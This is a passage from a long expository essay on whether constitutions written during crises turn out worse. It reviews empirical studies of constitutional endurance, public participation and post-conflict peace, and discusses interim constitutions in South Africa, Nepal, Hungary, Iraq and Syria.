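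An agreement also does little to bind people who did not make it. Burundi's peace process gave two main political camps the interim presidency in turn, for 18 months each. But the CNDD-FDD, a former rebel movement, won the election that followed. It had played no part in designing the constitution and, in Ginsburg and Bisarya's judgement, had little stake in carrying it out. Its president, Pierre Nkurunziza, served three terms and presided over grave human rights abuses.

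### Drafting against the last disaster

An assembly can vote to disregard its convener's instructions, but its members' memories of the past still limit what it does. The American legal scholar Donald Horowitz describes history as "the unseen framer at the table". In *Constitution-Making* (2006), he explains that framers write for the future but spend much of their effort correcting whatever went wrong most recently.

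His clearest example is Iraq, which was highly centralised under Saddam Hussein. The Kurdish and Shia leaders whose communities had suffered most from this then created one of the loosest federations in the world. Memory only partly explains this, because Kurdish leaders had other reasons to want their own region. Iraqis' memories also differed, and Sunni Arabs feared the loss of a strong central state more than its return.

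The American framers nearly made a similar mistake. Because they remembered the British Crown, they were inclined to give executive power to a weak committee. Gouverneur Morris and James Wilson talked them out of it by pointing to New York's recent success with a single governor.

West Germany's framers were reacting to Weimar. The British commentary of 1949 found in their draft Basic Law "a curious distrust of the people and the political parties", which it attributed to recent German experience. The draft did not let voters elect the president directly, and the framers deliberately left out the national referendums that the Weimar constitution had allowed. The commentary warned that power might pass to an oligarchy of senior civil servants. That did not happen, and the Basic Law has lasted more than 75 years.

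So looking backwards can help if the framers identify what actually failed. The West Germans had good reason to weaken the president, since Weimar's presidents had used their powers to bypass parliament. The case against referendums was weaker, because neither of Weimar's two national referendums passed.

Horowitz thinks framers could learn from a much wider range of countries, but most framers write a constitution only once and can't easily tell which foreign experience is relevant. They tend to copy a former colonial power or a famous democracy. It would be hard, for example, to persuade a Romanian drafter that the best model was in Senegal. Foreign advisers don't always help. Horowitz mentions a Norwegian consultant in the Balkans who kept recommending Norway's own electoral system. Deadlines make this worse because they seldom leave time to study an unfamiliar idea.

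For deeply divided countries, Horowitz would let experts prepare a coherent draft in private before public debate begins. He worries that negotiators will otherwise combine parts that don't fit together. Fiji, for example, adopted an electoral system meant to produce moderate governments, then added a rule that let any party with 10 percent of the seats join the cabinet. At the time, a party of that size was likely to be extremist. But leaving the draft to experts gives a lot of power to whoever chooses them.

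Precedent can also keep negotiators from raising a question. When Northern Ireland's parties negotiated the Good Friday Agreement in 1998, they hardly discussed the electoral system, because the region had used the single transferable vote before and the Irish Republic used it too. Under this system voters rank the candidates, so they can support people from both communities. After several elections in which few voters did so, people began to ask whether it was the right choice.

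## Whether constitutions born in crisis turn out worse

Weimar, Iraq and revolutionary France show how a crisis can damage a constitution, but not how often it does. In his essay on the channels of constitution-making, Elster calls the historical evidence mostly anecdotal and writes that cases can reveal mechanisms that may be at work, but not their net effects. Only about half of new constitutions follow a crisis, so researchers could compare those with the rest. But most of the large studies focus on narrower groups, such as constitutions written under foreign occupation or after a revolution.

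The meaning of "worse" is also unclear. Elster thinks nobody has an independent standard for a good constitution, so researchers use outcomes they can count or score. A constitution might fail early, leave the country less democratic, fail to prevent new violence, or contradict itself. These failures don't always occur together. General Pinochet's constitution for Chile, for example, institutionalised a dictatorship but outlived it in amended form.

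### Short lives

Half of all constitutions last no more than 19 years, according to Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton's *The Endurance of National Constitutions*. An earlier paper by Elkins and colleagues put the median at 18 years, based on 792 constitutions since 1789. About 7 percent lasted less than two years, and 19 percent reached fifty. The average lifespan was 32 years in Western Europe, 19 in Asia, 12 in Latin America and 10 in Africa.

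A short-lived constitution has not necessarily failed. Thomas Jefferson wanted every constitution to expire after 19 years, because most of the adults alive at its adoption would be dead by then. But frequent replacement can let leaders rewrite the rules for short-term advantage, and Elkins and colleagues point out that few countries besides France have stayed democratic while periodically replacing their constitutions.

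Their statistical model estimates what makes a constitution more likely to fall in a given year. Coups and lost wars raise the risk considerably, but the model includes them as events during a constitution's life and has no general measure of whether the constitution was born in a crisis. Crises before and after a constitution's adoption are also hard to separate in the data, because a coup counts as present in the year it happens and the next two. A coup that destroyed one constitution can therefore count as a shock to its successor. If the successor soon fails too, the model can't show whether the coup led to a bad text or just left the country unstable.

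The model does include two conditions around the time of adoption that often accompany a crisis. One is a change in the country's level of democracy. For each point that a country moved towards democracy on a scale from 0 to 20, the yearly risk of losing the new constitution was about 4 percent lower. After a ten-point move, it would be about a third lower (0.96¹⁰ ≈ 0.66). Moves that large often follow the collapse of a regime, so if upheaval generally produced fragile constitutions, we would expect the opposite. However, Elkins and colleagues call the support marginal, and the effect disappears in a version of the model that leaves out coups, wars and other shocks.

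### Constitutions written under occupation

The other circumstance is foreign occupation. Elkins and colleagues identified 89 occupations, of which 42 led to a new constitution during the occupation or within two years. These constitutions might fail once the foreign troops leave, because the occupier no longer enforces them and local leaders may have accepted terms they never meant to keep.

Constitutions written under occupation didn't last as long on average as others, but Ginsburg and colleagues report that the difference disappeared once the analysis allowed for other risk factors. In the 2007 model, occupation at birth multiplied the yearly risk of replacement by 1.04, which is close to no effect. The margin of error runs from roughly 0.6 to 1.7, so occupation could still make constitutions considerably more fragile or sturdier.

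The controlled result is also narrower than it seems. The model controls for how easy the constitution is to amend and whether a court can enforce it, and an occupier may have decided both. In effect, the model compares occupation constitutions with others that have similar rules. If an occupier shortens a constitution's life by imposing rigid rules, that harm is counted as an effect of the rules rather than of the occupation.

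Occupiers copy their own institutions only to a limited extent. Elkins and colleagues built an index of similarity between constitutions and found that occupation constitutions were, on average, moderately closer to the occupier's own. Japan's 1946 constitution somewhat resembles the American one, while Iraq's 2005 constitution resembles it very little.

### Does public participation make countries more democratic?

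New constitutions have a mixed record on democracy, and the results depend on the measure used. *When Talk Trumps Text* (Eisenstadt, LeVan and Maboudi, 2015) covers all 138 constitutions that 118 countries adopted between 1974 and 2011. Democracy scores on the Polity scale rose after 73 of them and fell or stayed the same after 45. The Unified Democracy Scores, which combine several existing measures, rose after 51 and fell after 72. The remaining cases lacked data.

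Eisenstadt and colleagues found that greater public participation in constitution-making predicted a higher level of democracy later, after allowing for wealth, ethnic diversity, natural resources and foreign aid. They were responding to Horowitz's claim that there was "not even a scintilla of evidence" that popular participation makes constitutions more durable or more democratic. They scored how far citizens took part in drafting, debate and ratification, and found that participation in drafting mattered much more than participation in the later stages. They conclude that a referendum is unlikely to make up for the "original sin" of excluding citizens from the drafting.

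This contradicts Elster's hourglass model, which calls for public hearings at the start and a public vote at the end, but shields the framers from the public while they write. It also suggests that a crisis does harm if it leads a small group to draft in private, as party leaders did in Baghdad in August 2005.

Negretto and Sánchez Talanquer (2018), in *Constitutional Origins and Liberal Democracy*, object to the way Eisenstadt and colleagues measure participation. A process can count as "popular" at the first stage if civil society had systematic input, the process was very transparent, or voters freely elected the drafters. The last criterion shows only that elected politicians wrote the text. An elected assembly wrote Bulgaria's illiberal 1991 constitution, for example, without any direct involvement by citizens. So the finding may reflect free elections rather than public participation.

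Negretto and Sánchez Talanquer also doubt that participation would protect democracy in a crisis. Frightened people may want a stronger executive and fewer rights. Even if they want to limit the government, they disagree on how, and they can seldom organise against a president who ignores the limits unless an opposition party leads them.

Evidence from Uganda gives these doubts some support. The political scientist Devra Moehler found that people who had taken part in making the constitution there were no more likely to support it than people who had not. Support depended more on what people thought of the governing movement and on what local elites told them.

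Governments also choose when to consult the public. In *Elite Fractures, Public Capture*, Martin (2025) found public consultation in 121 of 300 constitution-making processes between 1974 and 2021. Majority factions and newcomers to power in democracies used it to justify a break with the old order, while ruling coalitions in autocracies used it to preserve the way they shared power. Eritrea's provisional government drew more than 400,000 people into debates on its draft constitution in the 1990s, before the country became one of the world's most repressive dictatorships. If reformers are more likely to hold consultations, democracy may improve afterwards because reformers are in power, even if the consultations themselves have no effect.

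### Agreement among rival elites

Negretto and Sánchez-Talanquer think the outcome depends on whether politicians from several camps, each with its own supporters, have to agree on the text. When no camp can dictate terms, each has reason to insist on limits on the government that will protect it in opposition. The same balance of power then helps them enforce those limits. In the published version, they add that the benefit should be greatest in the first years, before the balance shifts and a strong incumbent can break the bargain. They report support for both predictions in data on constitutions from 1900 to 2015.

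They use a method called difference-in-differences, which compares changes rather than levels. Suppose liberal democracy has a score from 0 to 100. Countries whose rival parties agreed on a constitution rise from 50 to 62, while comparable countries without such an agreement rise from 45 to 52. A simple comparison of the final scores gives the agreement credit for 10 points, but the first group was already 5 points ahead. Comparing the changes gives

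(62 − 50) − (52 − 45) = 12 − 7 = 5.

This removes any permanent difference between the groups, such as a longer democratic tradition, and any worldwide trend that affects both equally. But it can't remove a difference in the groups' own trends. The 5 points are an effect of the agreement only if the first group would have risen by 7 points without it, as the second did.

That assumption is hard to defend after a crisis. A country that has just lost its dictator may already be moving quickly towards democracy before anyone starts drafting a constitution. If it would have gained 12 points anyway, the agreement had no effect. The spread of power that made the agreement necessary may also have protected the opposition even without the agreement.

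If Negretto and Sánchez-Talanquer are right, the effect of a crisis on democracy depends on the balance of power it leaves. In Poland in 1989, neither the Communists nor Solidarity could govern without the other's cooperation. A coup often leaves one group in control. Two equally severe crises could therefore have opposite effects, and an average across all crises might hide both.

### After revolutions

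A comparison of 36 constitutions that followed successful revolutions with 162 new constitutions written without one is evidence against Elster's account. Revolutions stir up more passion than most crises, so his account implies that they should produce some of the worst constitutions. The study matched each revolutionary case with countries that had looked similar beforehand, then compared what happened next.

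The countries that had revolutions were more likely to be democratic afterwards. This held for several measures of democracy, and also when revolutions that ended colonial rule or accompanied the fall of the Soviet Union were excluded. The revolutionary constitutions were much like others, though some evidence indicated that they were easier to amend. This suggests that their drafters were less sure of their own infallibility than the French framers whom Bentham mocked. The findings about design are less certain than those about democracy, because each design comparison rests on only about 16 to 21 revolutionary cases.

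Easier amendment is probably an advantage. Elkins and colleagues estimated that an easily amended constitution has a 70 percent chance of lasting fifty years, compared with 13 percent for one that is hard to amend. A leader who can change an inconvenient clause has less reason to discard the whole document.

The result on democracy is encouraging, but it reflects the combined effect of the revolution and the constitution. Removing a dictator may have made these countries more democratic even if their new constitutions were poor. The result also excludes failed revolutions. The main comparison covers only the next five years, and by that measure Weimar Germany, which adopted its constitution in 1919, would have looked like a success in 1924.

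### Renewed violence

Ginsburg and colleagues report figures from the political scientist Jennifer Widner on violence five years after ratification. Where voters had elected the main deliberative body, violence fell in about 42 percent of cases and stayed roughly the same in 35 percent. Where the executive had appointed it, violence fell in 24 percent and stayed roughly the same in 36 percent. Violence therefore rose in about 23 percent of cases with an elected body and 40 percent of those with an appointed one.

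The difference is large, but a country usually needs to be fairly orderly to elect an assembly. If fighting makes voting impossible, an appointed body may be the only choice. The more dangerous countries would then have appointed bodies even if the method of selection had no effect on violence.

Charlotte Fiedler's *Why Writing a New Constitution after Conflict Can Contribute to Peace* (2019), a German Development Institute briefing paper, covers 236 periods after internal armed conflicts between 1946 and 2010. In 62 of them, the country adopted a new constitution within 15 years of the fighting ending. These countries were significantly less likely to return to conflict, after controlling for factors such as wealth, the intensity of the earlier war, the number of armed factions and UN peacekeeping.

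All 236 periods followed a crisis, so the comparison can't show whether constitutions written in calm conditions do better. It is more relevant to whether a country should write a constitution after a crisis or leave things as they are, and it favours writing one.

Fiedler thinks drafting builds trust because former enemies have to work together for a long time. The 62 processes took about two years on average, and longer ones were associated with a lower risk of renewed conflict. Processes that lasted only a few months made no apparent difference to that risk. Rulers simply issued about a fifth of the constitutions, and these made no apparent difference either.

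Lasting peace could also be a cause of long drafting processes. A country that returns to war after six months cannot spend three years on a constitution, so long processes will tend to occur where peace is holding anyway. The model controls for how long peace has already lasted, which reduces this problem, but former enemies who expect peace to last also have more reason to negotiate. The longest processes include ten years in Cuba and seven in Pinochet's Chile, which are odd examples of trust-building. Fiedler acknowledges that autocrats may use a new constitution to strengthen repression, which can keep the peace for a while without any reconciliation.

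### Texts that contradict themselves

If crises often cause oversights like the one Elster sees in the Weimar constitution, texts written during crises should contain more contradictions and unworkable combinations of provisions. In 2009, Ginsburg and colleagues knew of no study that had systematically examined constitutions for coherence.

The examples have more to do with how many people took part than with panic. Kenya's attempt in the early 2000s involved more than 600 delegates and two bodies that each produced drafts, and the text appears to have suffered. More participants means more bargains, which can leave a constitution with parts that were never meant to fit together. Horowitz thinks a text that loses consistency this way may gain public acceptance.

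A constitution's length is easy to measure but is a poor proxy for its coherence. Brazil's 1988 constitution had more than 40,000 words when adopted, and critics find it unwieldy, yet it has lasted much longer than most in Latin America. Elkins and colleagues expected that long constitutions would not last as long as short ones, because detailed rules are hard to adapt, but found that they lasted slightly longer.

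A direct test would be laborious but feasible. Constitutional lawyers could search a random sample of constitutions for conflicts between articles, without knowing which countries or years the texts came from. Researchers could then check whether the constitutions written in crises had more conflicts. The lawyers would have to work from the original texts, because later amendments may have repaired the worst mistakes.

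### Who wrote the text and what they gave themselves

A crisis could also make constitutions worse by changing who writes them. Executives led 12 of the 37 post-conflict processes described earlier, and if framers favour their own institutions, those processes should produce weaker parliaments. One way to test this is with Ginsburg and colleagues' index, which measures the share of 21 parliamentary powers that a constitution contains. An average score of 0.38, for example, means about eight powers per constitution.

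| Central actor | Constitutions | Average score | Powers out of 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid assembly | 26 | 0.41 | 8.6 |
| Constituent assembly | 103 | 0.38 | 8.0 |
| Constituent legislature | 178 | 0.37 | 7.8 |
| Executive | 84 | 0.30 | 6.3 |

The gap between executives and the two main kinds of elected body remains after controlling for the year of adoption. Ginsburg and colleagues found no gap between legislatures and special assemblies, and they consider this rather strong evidence that legislatures don't favour themselves when they write constitutions. They reason that a country with a tradition of strong parliaments would probably both let its parliament write the constitution and give it wide powers. That should have raised the legislatures' score, but it was no higher than the special assemblies' score.

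Elster objects that the data include dictators' constitutions, such as Trujillo's. This suggests a bias in the other direction, because a dictator may have an obedient parliament pass a constitution that gives parliament very little power, and the low score then counts as restraint by legislators.

Trujillo's four texts can't have made much difference. Even if all four had been counted as the work of legislatures and had scored zero, removing them would raise the legislatures' average only from 0.37 to about 0.38. Raising it to 0.45 would require removing around 57 texts with an average score of 0.20, nearly a third of the group. The group's 178 texts may include that many by dictators, but someone would have to count them, and also remove the dictators' texts from the other groups.

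The hybrid assemblies are a better test of Elster's suspicion, because their members become the legislature after they finish the constitution. They score highest, as he would predict, but there are only 26 of them, and the difference from other assemblies is small.

Elster also describes cases of plain self-interest. After Napoleon's defeat in 1814, the victorious powers wanted any new regime to look like the French nation's choice, which gave Napoleon's Senate unexpected bargaining power. On 6 April the senators offered a draft constitution that gave them strong powers and extravagant economic privileges. Public indignation allowed Louis XVIII to defeat their plans. Averages based on adopted constitutions exclude attempts like this one, which failed after the framers demanded too much for themselves.

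### Why the comparisons don't isolate crisis

Countries with weak institutions, deep divisions or ambitious generals have more crises. The same problems tend to destroy constitutions, including those written in calm times. Constitutions born in crisis can therefore look worse even if the crisis itself did no harm.

In a hypothetical set of 200 constitutions, 100 are from stable countries and 100 from unstable ones. Seventy percent of those in stable countries last twenty years, compared with 30 percent in unstable countries. Crises precede 20 percent of the constitutions in stable countries and 80 percent of those in unstable countries, but a crisis has no effect on whether a constitution lasts.

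| | Written in a crisis | Written in calm |
|---|---|---|
| Stable countries | 20, of which 14 last | 80, of which 56 last |
| Unstable countries | 80, of which 24 last | 20, of which 6 last |
| All countries | 100, of which 38 last | 100, of which 62 last |

Overall, 38 percent of the crisis constitutions survive, compared with 62 percent of the others, although crisis has no effect in either kind of country. Anyone who compared only these totals would wrongly attribute the 24-point gap to crisis.

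Researchers can correct for this if they can measure instability. In the example, they can compare stable countries only with other stable countries. In practice, they measure some of the causes of instability and miss others. The model in *The Endurance of National Constitutions* covered constitutional design and the conditions of the time. Kyriacou and López Velásquez (2015) extended it to geography, diversity and historical legacies in *An Examination of the Long-Term Determinants of Constitutional Endurance*, because little was known about how such long-term factors affect a constitution's survival.

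Adding controls can also hide a real effect. If crises shorten drafting and short drafting leads to weaker courts, as Aydin-Cakir's results might suggest, then a model that compares only processes of equal length misses part of the harm that crises do. Controlling for occupation or amendment rules raises the same problem. Researchers should control for what a country was like before the crisis, but not for anything the crisis changed.

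The choice of process also has causes. Ginsburg and colleagues give the example of leaders who privately agree to democratise and then hold an open constitutional process as part of the deal. The agreement would then have caused both the open process and the democracy that followed. A crisis may have brought the leaders to agree, in which case it helped produce the democracy.

### A comparison that would

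The ideal experiment would randomly assign crises among countries writing constitutions. Nobody can do this, but outside shocks sometimes come close, as when the world price of a country's main export collapses for reasons unrelated to its politics.

Researchers could collect countries that began drafting in calm conditions and later suffered such a collapse, then compare those hit while the framers were at work with those hit a year or two after they finished. Both groups would have had the same kind of shock at nearly the same stage of their history, but only the first would have written under its influence. If the first group's constitutions contained more contradictions or gave the executive more power, the crisis would be the likely reason. Lifespans would be harder to compare, because a shock soon after a constitution is adopted may end it. The researchers would have to start counting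 only after both groups had been through the slump, and include the drafts that failed.

This would measure how a crisis affects drafting already under way, but not the effect of a crisis that makes people want a constitution in the first place, which matters most for Elster's paradoxes. Measuring that effect requires cases where the decision to start doesn't depend on the crisis. Some American states come fairly close, because they must ask voters at fixed intervals, often every twenty years, whether to call a constitutional convention, and some of those dates fall in bad times by chance. However, voters usually say no, and a state convention works under a federal constitution that stays in force if the convention fails.

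Another approach is to compare constitutions within one country, which keeps geography and much of the country's history the same. France and the Dominican Republic have written enough constitutions to make this possible. But a country can change a great deal between constitutions, and a failed constitution may have caused the crisis that followed it.

Even a well-designed study might have too few cases. If half of constitutions written in calm last 19 years but only 40 percent of those written in crisis do, researchers would need about 390 in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. Together, the two groups would include nearly all of the 792 constitutions that Elkins and colleagues counted since 1789. If only 30 percent of those written in crisis lasted that long, about 93 in each group would be enough. A study limited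 to countries that began drafting in calm and then suffered an outside shock would probably have far fewer than 93 per group.

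## Interim constitutions and other ways to postpone lasting choices

Nobody can yet say how much a crisis harms a constitution, but a country in crisis still has to decide how to proceed. Elster ended his 1995 essay with advice for such countries, but most of it is hard to follow during a crisis.

### Elster's advice of 1995

Elster is fairly confident about the first two recommendations in the table and more tentative about the rest. He discusses the conflict with crisis conditions only for the last recommendation, but most of the others conflict with them in similar ways.

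| Recommendation | Elster's reason | Difficulty in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Use a special assembly, and give the legislature no central part in ratification | Legislators favour their own institution | The country also needs laws, and may have no other elected body to pass them |
| Debate partly in closed committees and partly in public | Secrecy encourages bargaining over interests, and publicity encourages showing off | People who distrust their leaders want to see everything |
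| Elect the assembly by proportional representation | The framers should represent the whole country | Voting may be unsafe, and some groups may have no party yet |
| Have a single chamber | The usual arguments for two don't apply | Little |
| Meet outside the capital and other large cities, with no troops nearby | Crowds and soldiers can threaten the framers | The framers may need soldiers to protect them |
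| Keep experts to a minimum | Political compromises last longer, and lawyers resist useful ambiguity | Hurried drafters most need someone to check their work |
| Set a time limit | No group can get its way by stalling | Groups that already have a draft gain an advantage |
| Let some time pass before the constitution takes effect | Short-term and partisan motives count for less | The country needs rules at once |

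Elster thinks Spain came closest to the right mix of secrecy and publicity in 1978. The Spanish framers kept their committee's proceedings secret. They also let parties propose only individual provisions, not complete drafts, which limits the advantage of arriving with a finished text. De Gaulle's prepared plan of 1958 conflicted with much of Elster's advice, but the constitution it produced has lasted.

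### From the best process to fewer distortions

In his later essay on the channels of constitution-making, Elster is more modest. He starts from the philosopher John Rawls's distinction between several ways a procedure can be just. If one child cuts a cake and the other chooses a piece, the procedure reliably leads to a result we already know to be fair. A jury trial also has a correct result, but the jury sometimes fails to reach it. In other cases there is no separate standard for judging the result, and any result is fair as long as people followed a fair procedure.

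In Elster's view, constitution-making fits none of these, because it has no such standard and no procedure is free enough of distortion to make every result fair. He therefore settles for "impure procedural justice", under which a designer should reduce the distortions that rules can reduce, decide the remaining trade-offs by intuition and accept the result.

Some of these trade-offs have no clear answer. A larger assembly has more knowledge, but as Bentham pointed out, each member has less reason to study the issues because their vote matters less. Publicity restrains self-interest but can inflame passion. Elster still favours proportional representation, because framers need to know what troubles different parts of the population, but he now calls a delay of some years before the constitution takes effect "admittedly unrealistic".

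Removing distortions is a sensible aim when the assembly's own rules cause them. It helps less when the crisis causes them, because a convener who moves delegates to a quiet village still can't end a civil war.

Elster also points out that bargains in a constituent assembly are hard to enforce, because the members disband and can't punish one another later. For example, the Philadelphia compromise on the Senate originally barred it from introducing or amending money bills, but a later version of the text let it amend them. A minority that gives up power in return for promises has good reason to worry that they won't be kept.

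### South Africa's two stages

A country can wait to adopt a lasting constitution if it has acceptable rules in the meantime. An interim constitution can provide them, and South Africa's is the best-known example.

Under apartheid, a white minority held nearly all political power in South Africa. In February 1990 the government announced it was willing to negotiate with the liberation movements, of which the African National Congress (ANC) was the largest. The talks almost failed over who should write the new constitution. South Africa's Constitutional Court describes the deadlock in *Certification of the Constitution of the Republic of South Africa, 1996* (1996). The liberation movements insisted that only representatives elected by all adults could write it. The government and other minority groups were ready to give up power, but wanted a say in the new system first because they feared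 what an elected majority might do.

Neither side could impose its solution. Jackson cites the legal scholar Heinz Klug, who thinks that the shooting of ANC protesters in 1992 made it clear that the ANC could neither seize power by insurrection nor insist on an assembly without limits. The two sides agreed to split the work:

1. In November 1993 the unelected negotiators settled on an interim constitution, which the old parliament then enacted. It included 34 principles that the final constitution would have to follow.
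2. On 27 April 1994 all adults could vote for a new parliament. Its two chambers, sitting together, also formed the Constitutional Assembly, while a coalition governed the country.
3. The assembly had two years to adopt a final text by a two-thirds majority. It did so on 8 May 1996, with 86 percent in favour.
4. The new Constitutional Court compared the text with the principles and on 6 September refused to certify it.
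5. The assembly passed an amended text on 11 October, which the court approved on 4 December in *Certification of the Amended Text of the Constitution* (1996).

The final constitution came into force on 4 February 1997, just over five years after formal multi-party talks began, according to the *South Africa Country Report*.

Many of the principles were broad, calling for a separation of powers, independent courts, universally accepted rights and, in general, proportional representation. Others were specific, such as one that kept the coalition arrangements in place until 30 April 1999, whatever the assembly decided. The assembly's own rules for forming a government would therefore take effect only three years after it adopted them. In effect, this gave South Africa the delay that Elster thought was rarely possible for countries in crisis.

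### Why the court could refuse

Five political parties and 84 other groups and individuals sent the court objections, but the judges examined every provision, not just those challenged. They ruled only on whether the text followed the principles, not whether it was wise. They found that the text made constitutional amendments too easy and did not properly entrench the bill of rights. It also failed to protect the independence of the civil service commission and left gaps in the rules for local government.

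Provincial powers were the hardest issue. The final constitution could not make them "substantially less" than they were under the interim one, so the judges compared the two texts one power at a time. The provinces had lost some control over police, higher education, local government and traditional leaders. The judges thought these losses alone would have been acceptable. But the new text also made it easier for national law to override provincial law, and the judges found the combined changes too large. They admitted that part of this assessment was subjective. The parties had found it easier to agree on broad principles in 1993, but judges then had to decide in 1996 what the parties had agreed to.

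The principles, the two-year limit and the two-thirds rule were upstream constraints, while the court's approval was a downstream one. Upstream constraints often fail because the convener has lost its power by the time the assembly finishes. In South Africa the old government had lost much of its power, but the court could still enforce the principles because no final text could take effect without its approval.

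It also helped that if the court rejected the draft, the interim constitution stayed in force and the assembly could try again. A rejection therefore delayed the final constitution by a few months, whereas the Allies who wanted to reject West Germany's draft in 1949 risked losing the state they needed.

The ANC also could not adopt a constitution alone, because it held 312 of the assembly's 490 seats, 15 short of two-thirds. It had agreed to the principles, and much of their content matched what it had long demanded. Jackson also points to the self-restraint of the leaders on both sides, which no other country can copy from a legal text. Since all these conditions favoured compliance, the case can't show whether the court would have prevailed against a party that had the votes to ignore it.

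The democratic objection to all this is that unelected negotiators limited what elected representatives could write. The judges partly accepted it and wrote that the interim constitution had "no claim to lasting legitimacy or exemplary status". They considered the assembly bound only by the principles and the rules for adopting the final text.

South Africa also did not follow some of Elster's advice. Its assembly was an ordinary parliament, it met in the city where parliament sits, and it consulted experts throughout. But it followed his advice on proportional representation and a time limit, and it held both public and private sessions. The National Party, which had governed under apartheid, left the coalition in mid-1996, almost three years before its guaranteed place ran out. The guarantee may therefore have mattered more for reaching the agreement than for governing afterwards.

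### Arato's case for negotiating before the election

In *Time and Sequence in Changes of Constitutional Regimes*, the political theorist Arato (2014) turns South Africa's approach into a general method. Parties representing as many groups as possible first negotiate an interim constitution. They then hold free elections, and the elected assembly writes the final constitution. Arato calls this "post-sovereign" constitution-making because no single leader or assembly can claim to speak for the whole people at any stage.

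The order matters because an election ends uncertainty about who will hold power. The winners then have less reason to share it, and people they bring into the drafting without a mandate have less influence. Arato thinks this happened in Iraq, where the Sunni members joined the drafting after the election.

He mainly compares Egypt and Tunisia. After Egypt's 2011 uprising, the military command set the interim rules largely by itself. The Muslim Brotherhood won early elections decisively, and its allies pushed through a constitution in 2012 that lasted about half a year before another mass protest and a military takeover. In Tunisia, a broad commission negotiated the electoral law first. No party won a majority under that fairly proportional law, so the assembly had to compromise.

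Arato wrote in the year Tunisia adopted its constitution, which President Saied replaced eight years later. Colombia is a more lasting success. Its president negotiated the election rules with the main parties, and the constitution that followed in 1991 is still in force.

Arato expects parties to adopt the method mainly where an old elite can no longer rule and its opponents cannot yet do so. An old elite that feels secure will offer limited reforms, and revolutionaries who can take power will usually take it. The method's record is therefore hard to judge, because evenly matched parties might have written a decent constitution some other way. Arato concedes that nobody can rigorously prove that a more legitimate process leads to a better or more stable constitution, and he presents his view as a prudent judgment from experience. Still, he thinks even revolutionaries can borrow parts of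 the method, such as negotiating the election rules.

### Jackson's case for smaller steps

In the essay that also discusses the veil of ignorance, Jackson accepts Elster's first paradox and concludes from it that if a crisis makes one lasting constitution unlikely to succeed, a country may do better to settle some matters and leave others for later. She argues that the goal is for people to resolve disputes by law instead of force, and that writing a full constitution too early can get in the way.

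Germany and Japan made quick, complete breaks with the past after total defeat, when the occupiers met little resistance. Poland moved in steps, amending its Communist constitution in 1989, adopting a "Small Constitution" in 1992 that covered parliament and the executive but not rights, and completing a full text in 1997. Jackson notes that Elster cited Poland in 1995 as a case of stalled reform but came closer to her view in a 1998 book with Claus Offe and Ulrich Preuss. They suggested that not making a constitution can be wiser, since waiting had let the Poles put off disputes over the church and abortion.

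Her argument depends on separating how hard a constitution is to change from how long people expect it to last. An interim constitution can bind the government firmly for a few years, but groups that dislike it know they will have another chance, so they have less reason to wreck the talks.

Even a document's name can raise the stakes of negotiating it. Northern Ireland's parties signed an "agreement" in 1998, which let them share power without settling whether they belonged to Britain or Ireland. If they had called it a constitution, they might have had to settle that question.

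Jackson recognises that lower stakes may lead leaders to put less effort into a temporary text, and that a minority may need permanent guarantees before it will give anything up. South Africa dealt with this by adopting an interim constitution whose principles bound the drafters of the next one.

Hungary shows how piecemeal change can go wrong. In 1989 it amended almost 90 percent of its Communist constitution, intending to replace it later. In 2008 Jackson counted Hungary among the models that had arguably succeeded. But Hungary still had not written the replacement, and two-thirds of its single-chamber parliament could change any part of the constitution. In 2010 Viktor Orbán's Fidesz party and its ally won that majority with about 53 percent of the vote, and the next year they adopted a new constitution without the opposition's support. Arato thinks the mistake was to postpone the final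 constitution indefinitely and leave it to whichever party first won two-thirds of the seats. He doesn't blame the interim constitution itself.

### When the interim period drags on

Nepal adopted an interim constitution in 2007, after a ten-year civil war, and the next year elected an assembly to write a permanent one within two years. The assembly extended its own term four times and broke up in May 2012 without finishing it, mainly because the parties could not agree on how to divide the country into provinces. Voters elected a second assembly in 2013.

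In April 2015 an earthquake in Nepal killed nearly 9,000 people. Within seven weeks, leaders of four large parties signed a deal on the main disputes, and in September the assembly adopted a constitution. Elster and colleagues cite Mara Malagodi's conclusion that party leaders had largely bypassed the assembly, and she thinks Nepal had lost its "constitutional moment" through years of delay and infighting. Groups in the southern plains rejected the new provincial borders, and more than 40 people died in protests. Nepal had waited eight years and still ended with a hurried bargain among a few leaders, as Elster's second paradox would predict.

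South Africa and Nepal both gave their assemblies two years to write a constitution. South Africa's interim constitution set out what would happen if the assembly could not reach a two-thirds majority, including a referendum. Nepal's assembly could extend its own term. In late 2011 the Supreme Court ruled that the next extension must be the last, but it could not make the parties agree.

Iraq tried to postpone its hardest disputes by promising an early revision of its constitution. Three days before the October 2005 referendum, party leaders added an article requiring the next parliament to form a committee that would have four months to recommend amendments. Jackson reports that the committee apparently still did not exist in mid-2006. Any amendment would also have needed another referendum, with the same three-province veto. The Sunni Arabs had therefore received a promise of talks, and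 the existing text would stand if the talks failed.

### Temporary rules that become permanent

West Germany's Basic Law was meant to last only until the country reunited, but Germany kept it after reunification. Iraq also had an "interim" constitution for most of Saddam Hussein's rule. Anyone deciding whether to postpone a lasting choice should therefore ask how good the temporary rules would be if nobody replaced them.

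Suppose that a hurried permanent constitution would be worth 55 a year for twenty years, or 1,100 in total. The alternative is an interim constitution worth 50 a year for five years. After that, there is a chance *q* that a better text worth 75 a year replaces it. Otherwise the interim one stays. The total is

5 × 50 + 15 × (75*q* + 50(1 − *q*)) = 1,000 + 375*q*,

so waiting is the better choice if *q* is above about 27 percent. Now suppose that the interim constitution gives a ruler so much power that it would be worth only 40 a year after the first five years. The total falls to 850 + 525*q*, and the chance of replacing it must be above about 48 percent.

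Yet a constitution like that is probably harder to replace, because the person who benefits most from it is also best placed to block a new one. Rules that concentrate power are therefore likely to be the hardest to replace, even though they are the ones that most need to be replaceable.

### Syria's five-year declaration

Syria's present rules carry this risk. Rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. On 29 January 2025 the leaders of 18 armed factions named Ahmed al-Sharaa transitional president, gave him full executive powers and let him form a temporary legislature, according to *A Legal Political Analysis of the Constitutional Declaration* (2025) by SCM, a Syrian human rights group. On 13 March he issued a constitutional declaration to govern the country for five years. Brown, who followed the drafting of Iraq's constitution, calls it an interim constitution in *Syria's Leaders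 Show Their Intentions* (2025).

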